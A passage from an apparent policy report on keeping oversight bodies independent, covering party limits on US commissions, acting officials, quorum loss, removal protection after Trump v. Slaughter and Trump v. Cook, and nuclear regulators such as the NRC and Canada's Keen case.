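| George H. W. Bush (R) | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton (D) | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush (R) | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
| Obama (D) | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

From Clinton onwards, presidents appointed real opponents under party limits, though the sceptics were partly right about the 1980s. Between 2000 and 2014, Democrats appointed by a Republican president had almost the same views as those appointed by a Democrat, and the same was true of Republicans. A more divided country does not alone explain the change, because senior officials in posts without a party limit still held views close to the president's.

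Donations are an imperfect measure. The researchers found scores for only 80 percent of the appointees, and an ambitious person could donate to the other party to qualify for one of its seats. They compared FCC commissioners' donations before and after appointment and found no sign that commissioners had done this.

The gap was no wider when the other party controlled the Senate, as it should have been if senators had forced presidents to pick real opponents. Feinstein and Hemel think the better explanation is that presidents ran out of liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats to appoint. If so, a party limit brings in different views only where party membership predicts them. Party membership may predict views on AI safety testing less well than views on labour law, so a commission with three Republicans and two Democrats could still agree on the questions that matter most for its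 work.

Party limits also shorten a new president's wait for a majority. Without a limit, an eight-year president could leave behind five loyalists on a five-seat commission, and the successor would need three openings to outvote them. Under a limit, the departing president's party would hold at most three seats, and the successor would need to fill only one of them. After a change of party, presidents in Devins and Lewis's data took 13 to 14 months to get a majority from their own party, about half the 26 months they took to appoint a majority themselves. But if the next two terms to end belong to members of the new president's own party, the wait is as long as it would be without a limit.

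A party limit caps the number of seats the president's party can hold but doesn't reserve any for the other party. Presidents can appoint independents, although they did so in only seven of the 216 cases Feinstein and Hemel examined. At the US Commission on Civil Rights, two Republican members re-registered as independents, which let George W. Bush add two more Republicans. A president can also leave the other seats empty. In July 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had three Republicans and no Democrats. According to Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* (2026), the president does not have to replace a departing Republican with a Democrat.

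Requiring a supermajority for a commission's decisions, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, could close this gap. If a five-seat commission needs four votes to act and no party may hold more than three seats, the president's party cannot act alone. The rule has to specify four votes rather than four fifths of the members present, because three members of that party sitting alone could meet the second threshold.

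### Why party limits are in legal doubt

The Supreme Court has never decided whether party limits are constitutional. Lower courts dismissed two challenges in the 1990s without ruling on the question, because nobody could show that the president would have chosen someone else without the limits. The Justice Department argued against party limits in 1989 on the ground that the Constitution gives Congress only one check on the choice of senior officers, the Senate's consent.

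The June 2026 ruling strengthens the case against party limits. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with officers "with whom he cannot work". If Congress cannot make a president keep an opponent, it probably cannot make the president appoint one either. Defenders of party limits can reply that hiring and firing are separate questions and that Congress has imposed such limits since 1882.

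The ruling may also have weakened one of the objections to party limits. Some legal scholars had argued that these limits were unconstitutional only when combined with protection from dismissal, because the two together forced presidents to rely on people they could neither choose nor remove. Most commissions no longer have that combination. But without protection from dismissal, a party limit is much less effective, because the president can appoint someone from the other party to satisfy the law and dismiss them after the first unwelcome vote.

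### Empty posts and acting heads

A president who wants an agency to do less can leave its top posts empty. *Control without Confirmation* (Kinane, 2019) treats a vacancy as a choice between nominating someone, installing a temporary official and leaving the post empty. To get more out of an agency, a president needs someone in charge, and an acting head can start without Senate confirmation.

Kinane tested the theory on 10,331 yearly observations of Senate-confirmed posts in the 15 executive departments from 1977 to 2015. When presidents wanted to expand an agency's work, they were more likely to fill its influential vacant posts with acting officials. This fits the theory, but presidents also have practical reasons to fill important jobs quickly, which would produce much the same pattern. Between 1996 and 2016, nearly 40 percent of the vacancies that agencies reported to Congress's audit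 office never got a nominee.

Acting heads are also common in the cabinet. There were 147 acting cabinet secretaries and 171 confirmed ones between 1981 and 2020, according to *Modern Vacancies, Ancient Remedy*. O'Connell (2020), in *Actings*, examined their use since 1981. Earlier presidents relied on temporary leaders mainly at the start and end of an administration, and Trump used far more of them in the cabinet than his predecessors, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's summary of the findings, *New law journal article examines the role of acting officials*.

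O'Connell argues that acting officials are not always bad, because they keep the government stable during crises and transitions. They are often career staff who know the work better than an outsider would. They also sometimes defy the president. In January 2017 Sally Yates, an Obama appointee who was acting attorney general, refused to defend Trump's first travel ban, but Trump dismissed her the same day.

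US law only loosely limits how long an acting official can fill a Senate-confirmed post. The limit was 30 days until 1988 and 120 days until 1998. It is now 210 days, or about 300 at the start of a presidency. The clock stops while a nomination is before the Senate and starts again if the nomination fails, so an acting head can stay for two years or more. When time runs out, a department can often delegate the duties to the same person under another title. The Cato Institute's *Closing Vacancies Act's Biggest Loophole* reports that O'Connell counted at least 73 posts in April 2019 that had neither a confirmed nor an acting official, and whose duties had presumably been delegated in this way. None of these limits covers the director of CAISSI, because that post does not need Senate confirmation.

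Holdover rules prevent some vacancies by letting members serve past the end of their terms, but their wording can affect whether the president can replace those members without a Senate vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Recess Appointments* (2025) describes two court rulings on such rules. In one, the law let a member stay until a successor took office, and the court found that the seat became vacant when the term ended, so the president could fill it during a Senate recess without a vote. In the other, the law let the member stay for up to one year, and the court found no such vacancy while the member was still serving. A drafter who wants to keep the president from replacing holdover members without the Senate should probably set a time limit on their extra service.

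### Losing a quorum

The US law on acting officials does not apply to members of independent commissions, so an empty seat stays empty, and a commission with too many empty seats loses its quorum.

In January 2025, a single dismissal left the US National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) unable to decide cases, without any change to the law. The board needs three of its five members to decide a case, and two seats were already vacant when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. A district court reinstated her, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold. The board could issue no decisions for most of the year, until the Senate confirmed two new members in December. Regional staff kept investigating complaints, but a company that appealed a ruling could expect its case to wait.

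A low quorum creates the opposite risk. If two members are enough, a president who dismisses three opponents leaves two allies free to run the commission. A high quorum prevents that but makes the commission easier to shut down. On a five-seat board with a party limit of three, a quorum of four requires the president's party to have at least one member from outside that party present, but it also lets two such members stop all business by staying away.

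These trade-offs are worst for a body whose main job is to publish information. If a licensing commission loses its quorum, companies without a licence still lack permission to act. But an AI oversight body that only tests models and publishes the results would stop publishing, which a government with something to hide may want. Letting staff publish completed tests without a vote would avoid this problem.

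### When long terms protect loyalists

Long terms slow a new government's efforts to replace an oversight body's members, but they also keep the previous government's appointees in office. Critics call this entrenchment, and Hungary's Media Council, whose members serve nine-year terms, is an obvious example.

Defenders of staggered terms can answer that staggering delays each government's influence without prolonging it. If nobody resigns from a board like the NRC, a government that holds office for four years fills one seat a year and gets a majority in its third year. Its successor also needs three years to get a majority, so the old government's appointees control the board for as long as that government was in office, but with a three-year delay. At the Fed, a president who serves eight years would get a majority only at the end of the presidency and keep it for the next eight years.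 Whether that delay is acceptable depends partly on how much one trusts the next government.

Fixed terms can keep a former government's loyalists in office, so the first members' terms need to be staggered. Devins and Lewis note that a president who helps to create a commission chooses all its first members, and that a government afraid of losing power has good reason to create one. If five allies start five-year terms on the same day, the next government may have to wait five years for its first appointment. Giving the first members terms of one, two, three, four and five years reduces the wait for a majority to three years. Requiring the opposition's consent for the first members would help more, because fewer loyalists would be appointed.

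The law could also bar a government from making long appointments in its last months. That would stop the most blatant cases, such as giving an ally a nine-year term a few weeks before an election. But the rule would also lead to more vacancies and acting heads, and governments in some parliamentary systems do not know in advance when their last months will be.

Another argument for long terms is that they free appointees from the people who appointed them. Trump made Powell chair of the Fed in 2018 and soon attacked him for keeping interest rates too high. But members of US commissions now vote with their party quite reliably, whichever president appointed them, so a long term may do more to free an official from a particular president than from a party.

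## Protection against dismissal

A fixed term protects an official only if the government cannot end it early. Hundreds of US federal officers serve for a set number of years but have no protection from dismissal. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), their terms set a maximum time in office but do not guarantee a minimum.

### What a protection needs

For-cause removal rules allow dismissal only for a reason that the law accepts, but they give little protection if the government alone judges whether its reason is good enough. US laws often limit the grounds to "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", wording that Congress used for its railway regulator in 1887 and has copied many times since. The law on Federal Reserve governors allows removal "for cause" without listing grounds. A list makes it easier to tell when a government has broken the rule,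 because disagreement over policy is not on it.

When the law requires notice and a hearing, the government must state its charge and let the official answer before it decides. A determined president will probably go ahead with the dismissal anyway, but the charge and the answer give a court something to check. Some laws also require a second body to consent to the dismissal, as Britain's does for the senior members of the Office for Budget Responsibility.

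The official also needs a court that can review the reasons for dismissal and keep the official in the job in the meantime. Lawsuits can take so long that an official who wins still loses the post. Rebecca Slaughter, whom President Trump dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025, waited 15 months for the U.S. Supreme Court to rule against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). That wait would be a quarter of a five-year term. If back pay is the only remedy, a government can take control of the seat immediately and owe only the official's salary if it loses in court.

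### Humphrey's Executor

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Humphrey was two years into a seven-year term, and Roosevelt cited none of the legal grounds for dismissal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. It reasoned that the commissioners did "quasi-legislative" work by filling in the details of laws for Congress and "quasi-judicial" work by helping the courts with cases. The Court held that neither involved any part of the president's executive power.

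Dozens of commissions depend on this precedent for their members' protection against dismissal. Within weeks of the ruling, the House of Representatives added removal protection to the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB).

Humphrey was an odd model for independence. In a separate opinion in Slaughter's case, Justice Neil Gorsuch notes that Humphrey was a former congressman who seems to have got the job mainly through party loyalty. Humphrey also had close ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had investigated.

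Later rulings narrowed the precedent. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree, but it upheld job protection for a special prosecutor in the same case. In 2020 it struck down protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency. By 2025 *Humphrey's Executor* covered little more than commissions that closely resembled the FTC.

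### Trump v. Slaughter

When Trump began his second term, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The former chair resigned within weeks, as is customary, and Trump then dismissed the other two Democrats, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, but on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

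Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority and Justice Sonia Sotomayor for the dissenters. Their arguments line up as follows:

| Step in the majority's argument | The dissent's objection |
|---|---|
| The Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one president. The framers considered a council and rejected it. | Having a single president does not settle how freely that person may dismiss officials. Parliament often limited the English Crown's power to do so. |
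| One person cannot carry out all the laws, so other officials act as the president's assistants and use the president's power. | Congress creates their offices, and the president needs the Senate's consent to fill the senior ones. |
| The president must ensure that officials carry out the laws faithfully, and cannot answer for assistants who are safe from dismissal. | The clause on faithful execution imposes a duty and grants no power. For-cause rules already let the president dismiss officials who neglect their work. |
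| The First Congress recognised the president's removal power in 1789, and early presidents agreed. | That Congress decided only that the president could dismiss officials without the Senate's consent. It did not decide whether a law could limit the reasons. |
| *Myers v. United States* confirmed the power in 1926, and *Humphrey's Executor* covered only agencies with no executive power. | *Myers* was about a law requiring the Senate's consent to a dismissal. Congress and more than a dozen presidents relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years. |
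| The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. This is executive work, so the president may dismiss its members at will. | The FTC could already investigate, make rules and bring cases in 1935. If it has gained too much power since, the Court could strike down the new powers instead. |

The majority's argument is strongest in the last row, because suing a company on behalf of the United States is hard to describe as anything but executive work. Sotomayor does not describe it otherwise. She argues that Congress may protect some officials who exercise executive power from dismissal, so the case depends on the earlier steps, especially the events of 1789.

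That year the House of Representatives was debating a bill to set up a department of foreign affairs. The draft said that the president could remove the department's head. James Madison and his allies thought this wording might suggest that the power came from Congress, so they replaced it with a clause about who would look after the records after the president removed the head. Roberts concludes that the power comes from the Constitution and that Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit pardons. Sotomayor answers that no version of the bill mentioned limits on the grounds for dismissal. She says that Saikrishna Prakash, a legal scholar whose later work Roberts relies on, reached the same view in 2006.

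Both sides also cite Madison. He said Congress had no right to "diminish or modify" the executive power, but he also saw "strong reasons" why the comptroller of the treasury, whose work was partly judicial, should not serve at the president's pleasure. Roberts replies that Madison's actual proposal would have let the president dismiss the comptroller at any time. The record from 1789 seems too thin to support a rule this broad. It offers the dissent little support either, since Congress did not begin to protect commissions like the FTC until almost a century later.

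The justices also disagree about what independence achieves. Roberts argues that officials independent of the president tend to become more dependent on Congress, and he quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who as a justice joined the dissent. He adds that voters need to know whom to blame. Sotomayor thinks that continuity and impartiality also matter, and that presidents can steer a commission in other ways, such as by choosing its chair or through the budget. As evidence, she cites shifts in the FTC's priorities under Presidents Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. These shifts show that presidents had some power over the FTC, but they also suggest that protection from dismissal had not kept politics out of it. Neither Roberts nor Sotomayor offers data on whether protected commissions made better decisions.

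Sotomayor expects the ruling to reach dozens of agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where Trump had already dismissed a member in June 2025. She warns that a president could keep dismissing members until only the chair was left. Gorsuch voted with the majority but shares some of her concern. He writes that Congress may have given these commissions so much power only because it expected them to be independent, and that the president now controls that power. A company that has angered the White House might survive an investigation by one agency and then face a hostile new rule from another.

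### What the Court left open

The ruling applies to officials who exercise executive power. The Court did not define the limits of that power because it found that the FTC was well inside them. Roberts wrote that Congress may still set up independent agencies to help with its own work. A body that only investigates and informs might qualify, and perhaps so might one that only tests AI models. The comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, already has strong protection. Congress can remove the comptroller general by joint resolution only for five reasons listed in law, and only after notice and a hearing.

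The Court also did not decide the question of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. Their judges lack the life tenure that Article III gives other federal judges, and some can be dismissed only for listed reasons. It also left room for functions that the executive branch has not traditionally handled, and named the Federal Reserve as a possible example. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority opinion except for the part that leaves these questions open.

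Protection for inferior officers, who work under a Senate-confirmed superior, is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that in two earlier cases, almost a century apart, the Court let Congress restrict the dismissal of certain inferior officers appointed by a department head. It is unclear whether those restrictions are still valid, and whether the president could bypass the department head and dismiss such an officer directly. The ruling may also affect the judges who hear cases inside agencies, and even ordinary civil servants.

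### What Congress can still use

Congress can take back the powers it gave to a commission, split them among several agencies or abolish the commission. But the president can veto such a law. As Gorsuch points out, Congress may therefore need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to recover a power it gave away by simple majority.

Congress can also still require Senate consent, quorums and supermajority votes, and it could extend the consent requirement to inferior officers whom department heads now appoint alone. But these tools can only stop a commission from acting.

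Procedural rules may limit the effects of dismissals, although they protect nobody's job. The Administrative Procedure Act governs how agencies make rules and decide cases, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general rules of this kind. If a president replaces a whole commission with loyalists, the new members generally have to give public reasons for reversing a rule, and a court can check those reasons. This works much less well when an agency quietly decides not to investigate, because there is usually no decision for a court to review.

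### Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve

On the day it decided Slaughter's case, the Court voted five to four to protect Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) whose term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. It said that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Five days later, he announced that he was dismissing her for cause, which no president had tried with a Fed governor in the bank's 111 years.

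Cook sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office during the case. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. It argued that courts could not review the president's finding of cause, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness would count as cause, and that a court could not keep her in office while the case continued. The Court rejected all three arguments and said that accepting any one of them would in effect turn for-cause protection into at-will employment.

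The majority found Cook's own definition of cause too narrow. She argued that it covered only poor performance in office and ineligibility for the post, which would have ruled out the mortgage allegations. The Court instead set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The main question is whether the charge shows real unfitness or is just a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. Under a lower threshold, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would have that in mind when they voted.

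Cook's case could be decided either way under this test. Mortgage fraud is a serious charge against someone who helps supervise banks. But the president demanded her resignation so quickly that he seems not to have examined the evidence first.

The Court did not apply the test, because it found that Trump had skipped the hearing. It had held in two rulings from the early 1900s that an official with a fixed term must get notice and a hearing before dismissal. An exchange of documents may be enough for the hearing. But Cook was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and a post on social media provided none of these. Thomas objected in his dissent that the Federal Reserve Act does not mention a hearing, while dozens of other laws explicitly require one.

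One of those laws covers the NLRB, whose members can be dismissed only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, after notice and a hearing. This wording is stronger than the Fed's bare "for cause", but it did not keep Gwynne Wilcox in office while her case continued. For US agencies that exercise executive power, careful drafting of a removal clause now seems to matter less than whether the Court regards the agency as an exception.

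The Court made the Fed an exception for historical reasons. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and made its directors answerable only to private shareholders. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the president appointed and could remove only five of the 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton had warned that suspicion of political control would ruin a national bank's credit just when the country needed it most. Roberts concluded that the Fed continues this tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics.

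Thomas argued that the early banks had no power to regulate anyone, whereas the Fed's board writes binding rules, imposes fines and bans people from banking. He added that the Fed's designers modeled it on European central banks and ridiculed the American tradition. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" with the ruling against Slaughter and asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" Justices Samuel Alito and Gorsuch also dissented but did not address this conflict, because the government had not challenged the Fed's protection.

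Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted with the majority in both cases. Barrett's question is hard to answer because the Fed's board also does much of the work that made the FTC executive. Kavanaugh argued that even temporary doubt about the Fed's independence could cause economic turmoil, and this practical concern may explain the exception better than the history does. The majority also declined to say that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers unrelated to monetary policy, so placing another regulator inside the Fed would be a risky way to gain protection.

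The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far. It says the Court may look for similar precedents from the founding era if other agencies ask for the same treatment. Few modern regulators have such a precedent. In early July 2026, Cook was still in office and no court had established the facts about her mortgages. The ruling lets the president try to dismiss her again after a proper hearing, and she could then ask the courts to review his reasons.

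### A suspended governor in Latvia

European law protects central bank governors more explicitly. Under the statute of the European Central Bank (ECB), a member state may dismiss the governor of its national central bank only for serious misconduct or if the governor no longer meets the conditions for the job. The governor's term must be at least five years. Either the governor or the ECB's Governing Council can challenge a dismissal before the EU's Court of Justice, so national courts do not make the final decision.

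Latvia tested this rule in February 2018, when its anti-corruption bureau detained the central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of bribery and then barred him from his duties. He and the ECB both challenged the ban at the Court of Justice. Latvia argued that the rule on dismissal did not apply because it had only suspended him. The court disagreed, because a government could otherwise use temporary bans to put pressure on a governor. In February 2019 it annulled the suspension because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct.

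The protection was strong but slow. Rimšēvičs was barred from his duties for a year of his six-year term, and he had only about ten months left when the court ruled. Before that ruling, in July 2018, the court ordered Latvia to let him name a substitute for the ECB's Governing Council. Cook, by contrast, kept her post throughout.

The European rule has the different advantage of being part of the EU treaties, so no national parliament can repeal the protection of central bank governors on its own. Hungary's new parliament, by contrast, could end the terms of the whole Media Council with a single law.

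The ruling did not clear Rimšēvičs of bribery, and a Latvian court convicted him in 2023. He appealed. Strict protection can therefore keep someone in office who later turns out to be guilty. Under the rule, however, the suspension could have stood if the government had shown the court sufficient evidence. The US Supreme Court also lacked sufficient evidence in Cook's case, because nobody had put the mortgage documents in the record.

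## Nuclear regulators and the ministries that promote the industry

Protecting a safety regulator's leaders from dismissal helps less if the minister above them is also trying to get reactors built. Functional separation is the rule that a safety regulator must not answer to the ministry that promotes the technology. Countries with nuclear power widely accept the rule, but the international texts that set it out contain little on who should choose the regulator's leaders or when a government may dismiss them.

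### From one agency to two

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics doubted that the same officials could do both jobs well, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, while promotion went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Even so, four of the NRC's first five commissioners had experience at the Atomic Energy Commission, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026).

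The international rule came twenty years later in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments drafted between 1992 and 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl (International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 2024). Article 8 requires "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (Lexaris, *Convention on nuclear safety*). The IAEA's safety principles call for "an independent regulatory body" (IAEA, *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety*). Its more detailed requirements use the term "functional separation" and list political and economic pressure among the influences a regulator must be free from.

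Because Article 8 requires only a separation of functions, a government can claim to comply while keeping the regulator inside the ministry that promotes the industry. Japan did this from 2001, when it placed its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency within the economy ministry. An IAEA review team concluded in 2007 that the agency was "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy branch, but suggested making this clearer in law. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

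Japan's parliamentary inquiry, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and that the government, the regulators and the plant's owner had colluded. The regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could knock out all electricity at the site. The inquiry also criticised the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body outside the economy ministry. In the early 1990s, the commission had asked power companies to help write the explanation of why they did not need to prepare for a long power failure. Moving the regulator out of the ministry would therefore not have been enough, because the companies also influenced a body that was already outside it.

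### Five appointment procedures

Japan replaced both bodies in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which it attached to the environment ministry. The table compares its appointment rules with those of four other regulators.

| Regulator | Who appoints | Who can refuse | Term | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | President | Senate | 5 years, staggered, renewable | By statute, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance; since June 2026 probably at will |
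| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority | Prime minister | Both houses of parliament | 5 years, renewable | Listed grounds, such as incapacity or misconduct |
| France's ASNR | President (chair and two members); heads of the two parliamentary chambers (one member each) | For the chair, parliamentary committees, by three fifths of votes | 6 years, not renewable | Incapacity or breach of duty, after a vote of the other members |
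| Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission | Cabinet | Nobody | Up to 5 years, renewable | Members for cause; president at will |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Minister (chair and other non-executives) | Nobody | Set in each appointment | Listed grounds, including unfitness |

Britain has no binding veto, but it chose the responsible minister with some care. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation became a separate public body in 2014, the government placed it under the Department for Work and Pensions, which does not promote the nuclear industry. In Canada, the natural resources minister, whose department also handles energy policy, recommends members of the nuclear safety commission to the cabinet.

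Exceptions can also weaken a parliament's veto over appointments. In September 2012 Japan's prime minister, Yoshihiko Noda, used an emergency provision to appoint all five of the authority's first members without parliament's consent. Parliament consented five months later, when rejecting them would have left the new regulator without leaders.

Separating a nuclear regulator from the ministry that promotes the industry does not stop people from moving between them. Pierre-Marie Abadie, whom President Macron chose to chair France's regulator in 2024, had earlier run the energy ministry's energy directorate and then the national radioactive waste agency. Such a career brings useful knowledge, and a strict ban on such moves would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

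### Linda Keen and the Chalk River reactor

In 2007 a single reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, produced more than half of the world's medical isotopes, according to Physics World's *Canada replaces nuclear-safety chief* (2008). Doctors use these isotopes to diagnose and treat patients. A state-owned company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), ran the reactor under a licence that required two cooling pumps to have an emergency power supply, so that water would keep flowing after an earthquake or a power cut. During a routine shutdown in November, AECL confirmed that it had never connected the pumps to that supply.

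The Federal Court of Canada's judgment in *Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009) sets out what followed. AECL first proposed restarting with one pump connected. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission replied that this would require changing the licence, and therefore a hearing and evidence that the plan was safe. AECL dropped the idea on 2 December and returned to it on 7 December. The next day, a Saturday, the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, asked the commission's president, Linda Keen, to hold a hearing immediately. She answered that AECL had not yet applied, but that she could speed up the hearing once it did. AECL promised the documents by 13 December.

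The government did not wait for them, and on 11 December it delivered a formal directive requiring the commission to take account of patients who needed isotopes. That afternoon it introduced a bill in parliament. The bill became law the next day and allowed the reactor to run for 120 days despite the conditions in its licence.

On 27 December Lunn wrote to Keen that he doubted her judgement and might recommend ending her presidency. She replied with an eight-page letter and a 27-page account of events, and asked for an independent review. A week later, on 15 January 2008, the cabinet removed her as president. She remained an ordinary member at about the same salary until she resigned in September. Her successor as president, Michael Binder, was a senior civil servant.

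According to World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator*, the government argued that the shortage threatened patients' health and that Keen could have used the commission's power to act on its own initiative. The law does let the commission amend a licence without an application. Keen thought the law required strict compliance with licence conditions in all circumstances. She also pointed out that Lunn's letter did not accuse her of personal misconduct.

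Parliament could resolve the isotope shortage by publicly passing a law and taking responsibility for the risk. Removing Keen a month later did not help patients further, but it gave her successors a reason to consider how the minister would react in the next dispute. The case also shows why functional separation matters, because Lunn was the minister responsible for both the regulator and the state company whose licence breach had caused the shutdown.

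Keen asked the Federal Court to declare her removal unlawful. Under the Nuclear Safety and Control Act, members serve "during good behaviour" and can be removed only for cause, but the Act does not mention the president's tenure. Under Canadian law, a public officer serves at the government's pleasure unless the statute or the terms of appointment provide otherwise. The document appointing Keen in 2000 made her a member during good behaviour and president "during Our Pleasure".

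In April 2009 Justice Roger Hughes ruled against Keen because, as president, she was entitled only to notice and a chance to respond, and Lunn had given her both. Hughes added that the government's procedure would have been clearly unfair if the presidency had carried the same protection as the membership, because the government never gave adequate grounds. Keen's lawyers also relied on the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but Hughes knew of nothing in it about a president's security of tenure.

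One more sentence in the Act would probably have changed the result. If a government can demote the head of a regulator without changing its membership, it can replace the person who runs the staff and assigns the cases and still claim to have respected the members' independence. The US president can demote the chair of the NRC in the same way.

### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

President Trump went further and dismissed a commissioner, the Democrat Christopher Hanson. An email on 13 June 2025 ended Hanson's position "effective immediately" and gave no reason, according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). A White House spokeswoman said that organisations are more effective "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Trump had first appointed Hanson in 2020, NOTUS reported. President Biden later made him chair and gave him a second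 term, due to end in 2029. Geiger found no earlier dismissal of a sitting commissioner in the agency's history.

Three senators objected in *Murray, Whitehouse, Heinrich Statement on Trump Firing NRC Commissioner Hanson* that the statute allowed removal only for cause. Republicans later defended the dismissal by alleging that Hanson had slowed reactor approvals, according to E&E News' *NRC nominee vows to promote safety, independence*. If true, that might have counted as inefficiency, but the dismissal email made no such charge, so Hanson had nothing to answer. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling a year later made the question of cause largely irrelevant in practice.

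Some supporters of nuclear power objected too. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body, warned that removing commissioners arbitrarily "creates regulatory uncertainty" and could delay new reactors. Investors in a plant that will run for decades need licences that the next president will not challenge.

The dismissal worried at least some of Hanson's colleagues. By September 2025 one commissioner had resigned and only three of the five seats were filled, the minimum for a quorum. *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing* (Camacho, Portuondo and Behr, 2025) reports that two of the three, the Democrats Matthew Marzano and Bradley Crowell, told a Senate committee that the White House might fire them. Marzano said the commission would not license an unsafe reactor, but that it was a "possibility" he would lose his job for refusing. The Republican chair, David Wright, said outside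 factors would not affect his decisions. The testimony is evidence that some commissioners feared dismissal, which is enough to weaken the commission's actual independence, but it does not show that anyone changed a vote.

The commission had five members again by the end of the year. Ho Nieh took Hanson's seat in December 2025, and Trump made him chair in January. In late 2026 the members were three Republicans (Nieh, Wright and Douglas Weaver) and two Democrats (Crowell and Marzano). Weaver's full term began in June and runs to 2031, according to the NRC (2026). Crowell's term is the next to end, in June 2027.

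Nieh is hard to classify as a mere loyalist, because he had worked at the NRC for more than 20 years and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who had condemned Hanson's removal, supported advancing the nomination (Camacho 2026, *Trump replaces NRC chair as he remakes agency*). But Nieh also came from a power company, and three of the five current members have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. Their experience may make them better at the job, but it also makes industry capture a more pressing question than when few commissioners had such ties.

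### Control without a dismissal

Trump also gained influence over the commission's rules regardless of who sits on it. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit all significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews regulations. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) notes that OIRA had not historically reviewed these agencies' rules.

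NRC commissioners used to vote on draft rules on the public record and publish their reasons. They now vote in private, and OIRA then has up to 90 days to review and change the rule, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The votes become public only when the rule is final. If the commission and OIRA cannot agree, the president decides, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*. Stephen Burns, a former chair, complained that the process had become less transparent. At the Senate hearing, Wright said he thought the commission had submitted about 18 actions by then and that he had seen no pressure to change safety rules, but he was not sure whether the White House had the power to change them.

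A president who has the final say over a regulator's rules has less need to replace its members. That president could control even a commission with long terms, a demanding veto and strong protection from dismissal. Outsiders would find this control hard to detect, because the public sees a draft only after the president and the regulator have agreed on it.

In May 2025 Trump signed a second order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (White House, 2025). It required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, cut staff overall, and decide on any new reactor within 18 months. It also declared that the commission's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power". This partly reverses the split of 1974, but Congress had already moved in the same direction with the 2024 ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy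 unnecessarily. To that extent Congress changed the NRC's mandate, and following it is not political capture.

The Energy Department's role is harder to reconcile with functional separation. Wright confirmed to the Senate that one of the department's lawyers had said at a spring 2025 meeting that the NRC would more or less "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had approved. Wright said he had refused. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets companies cite an earlier approval by either department as evidence that a design is safe. Applicants must still show how that approval meets the NRC's own requirements. Whether the rule leads to sensible reuse of evidence or to rubber-stamping will depend on how closely NRC staff examine the evidence. Three current officials have said anonymously that the commission makes major decisions only with the consent of the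 Energy Department or the White House, according to an excerpt in The Jackpot's *How the NRC Lost Its Independence*.

### Was the independent regulator too slow?

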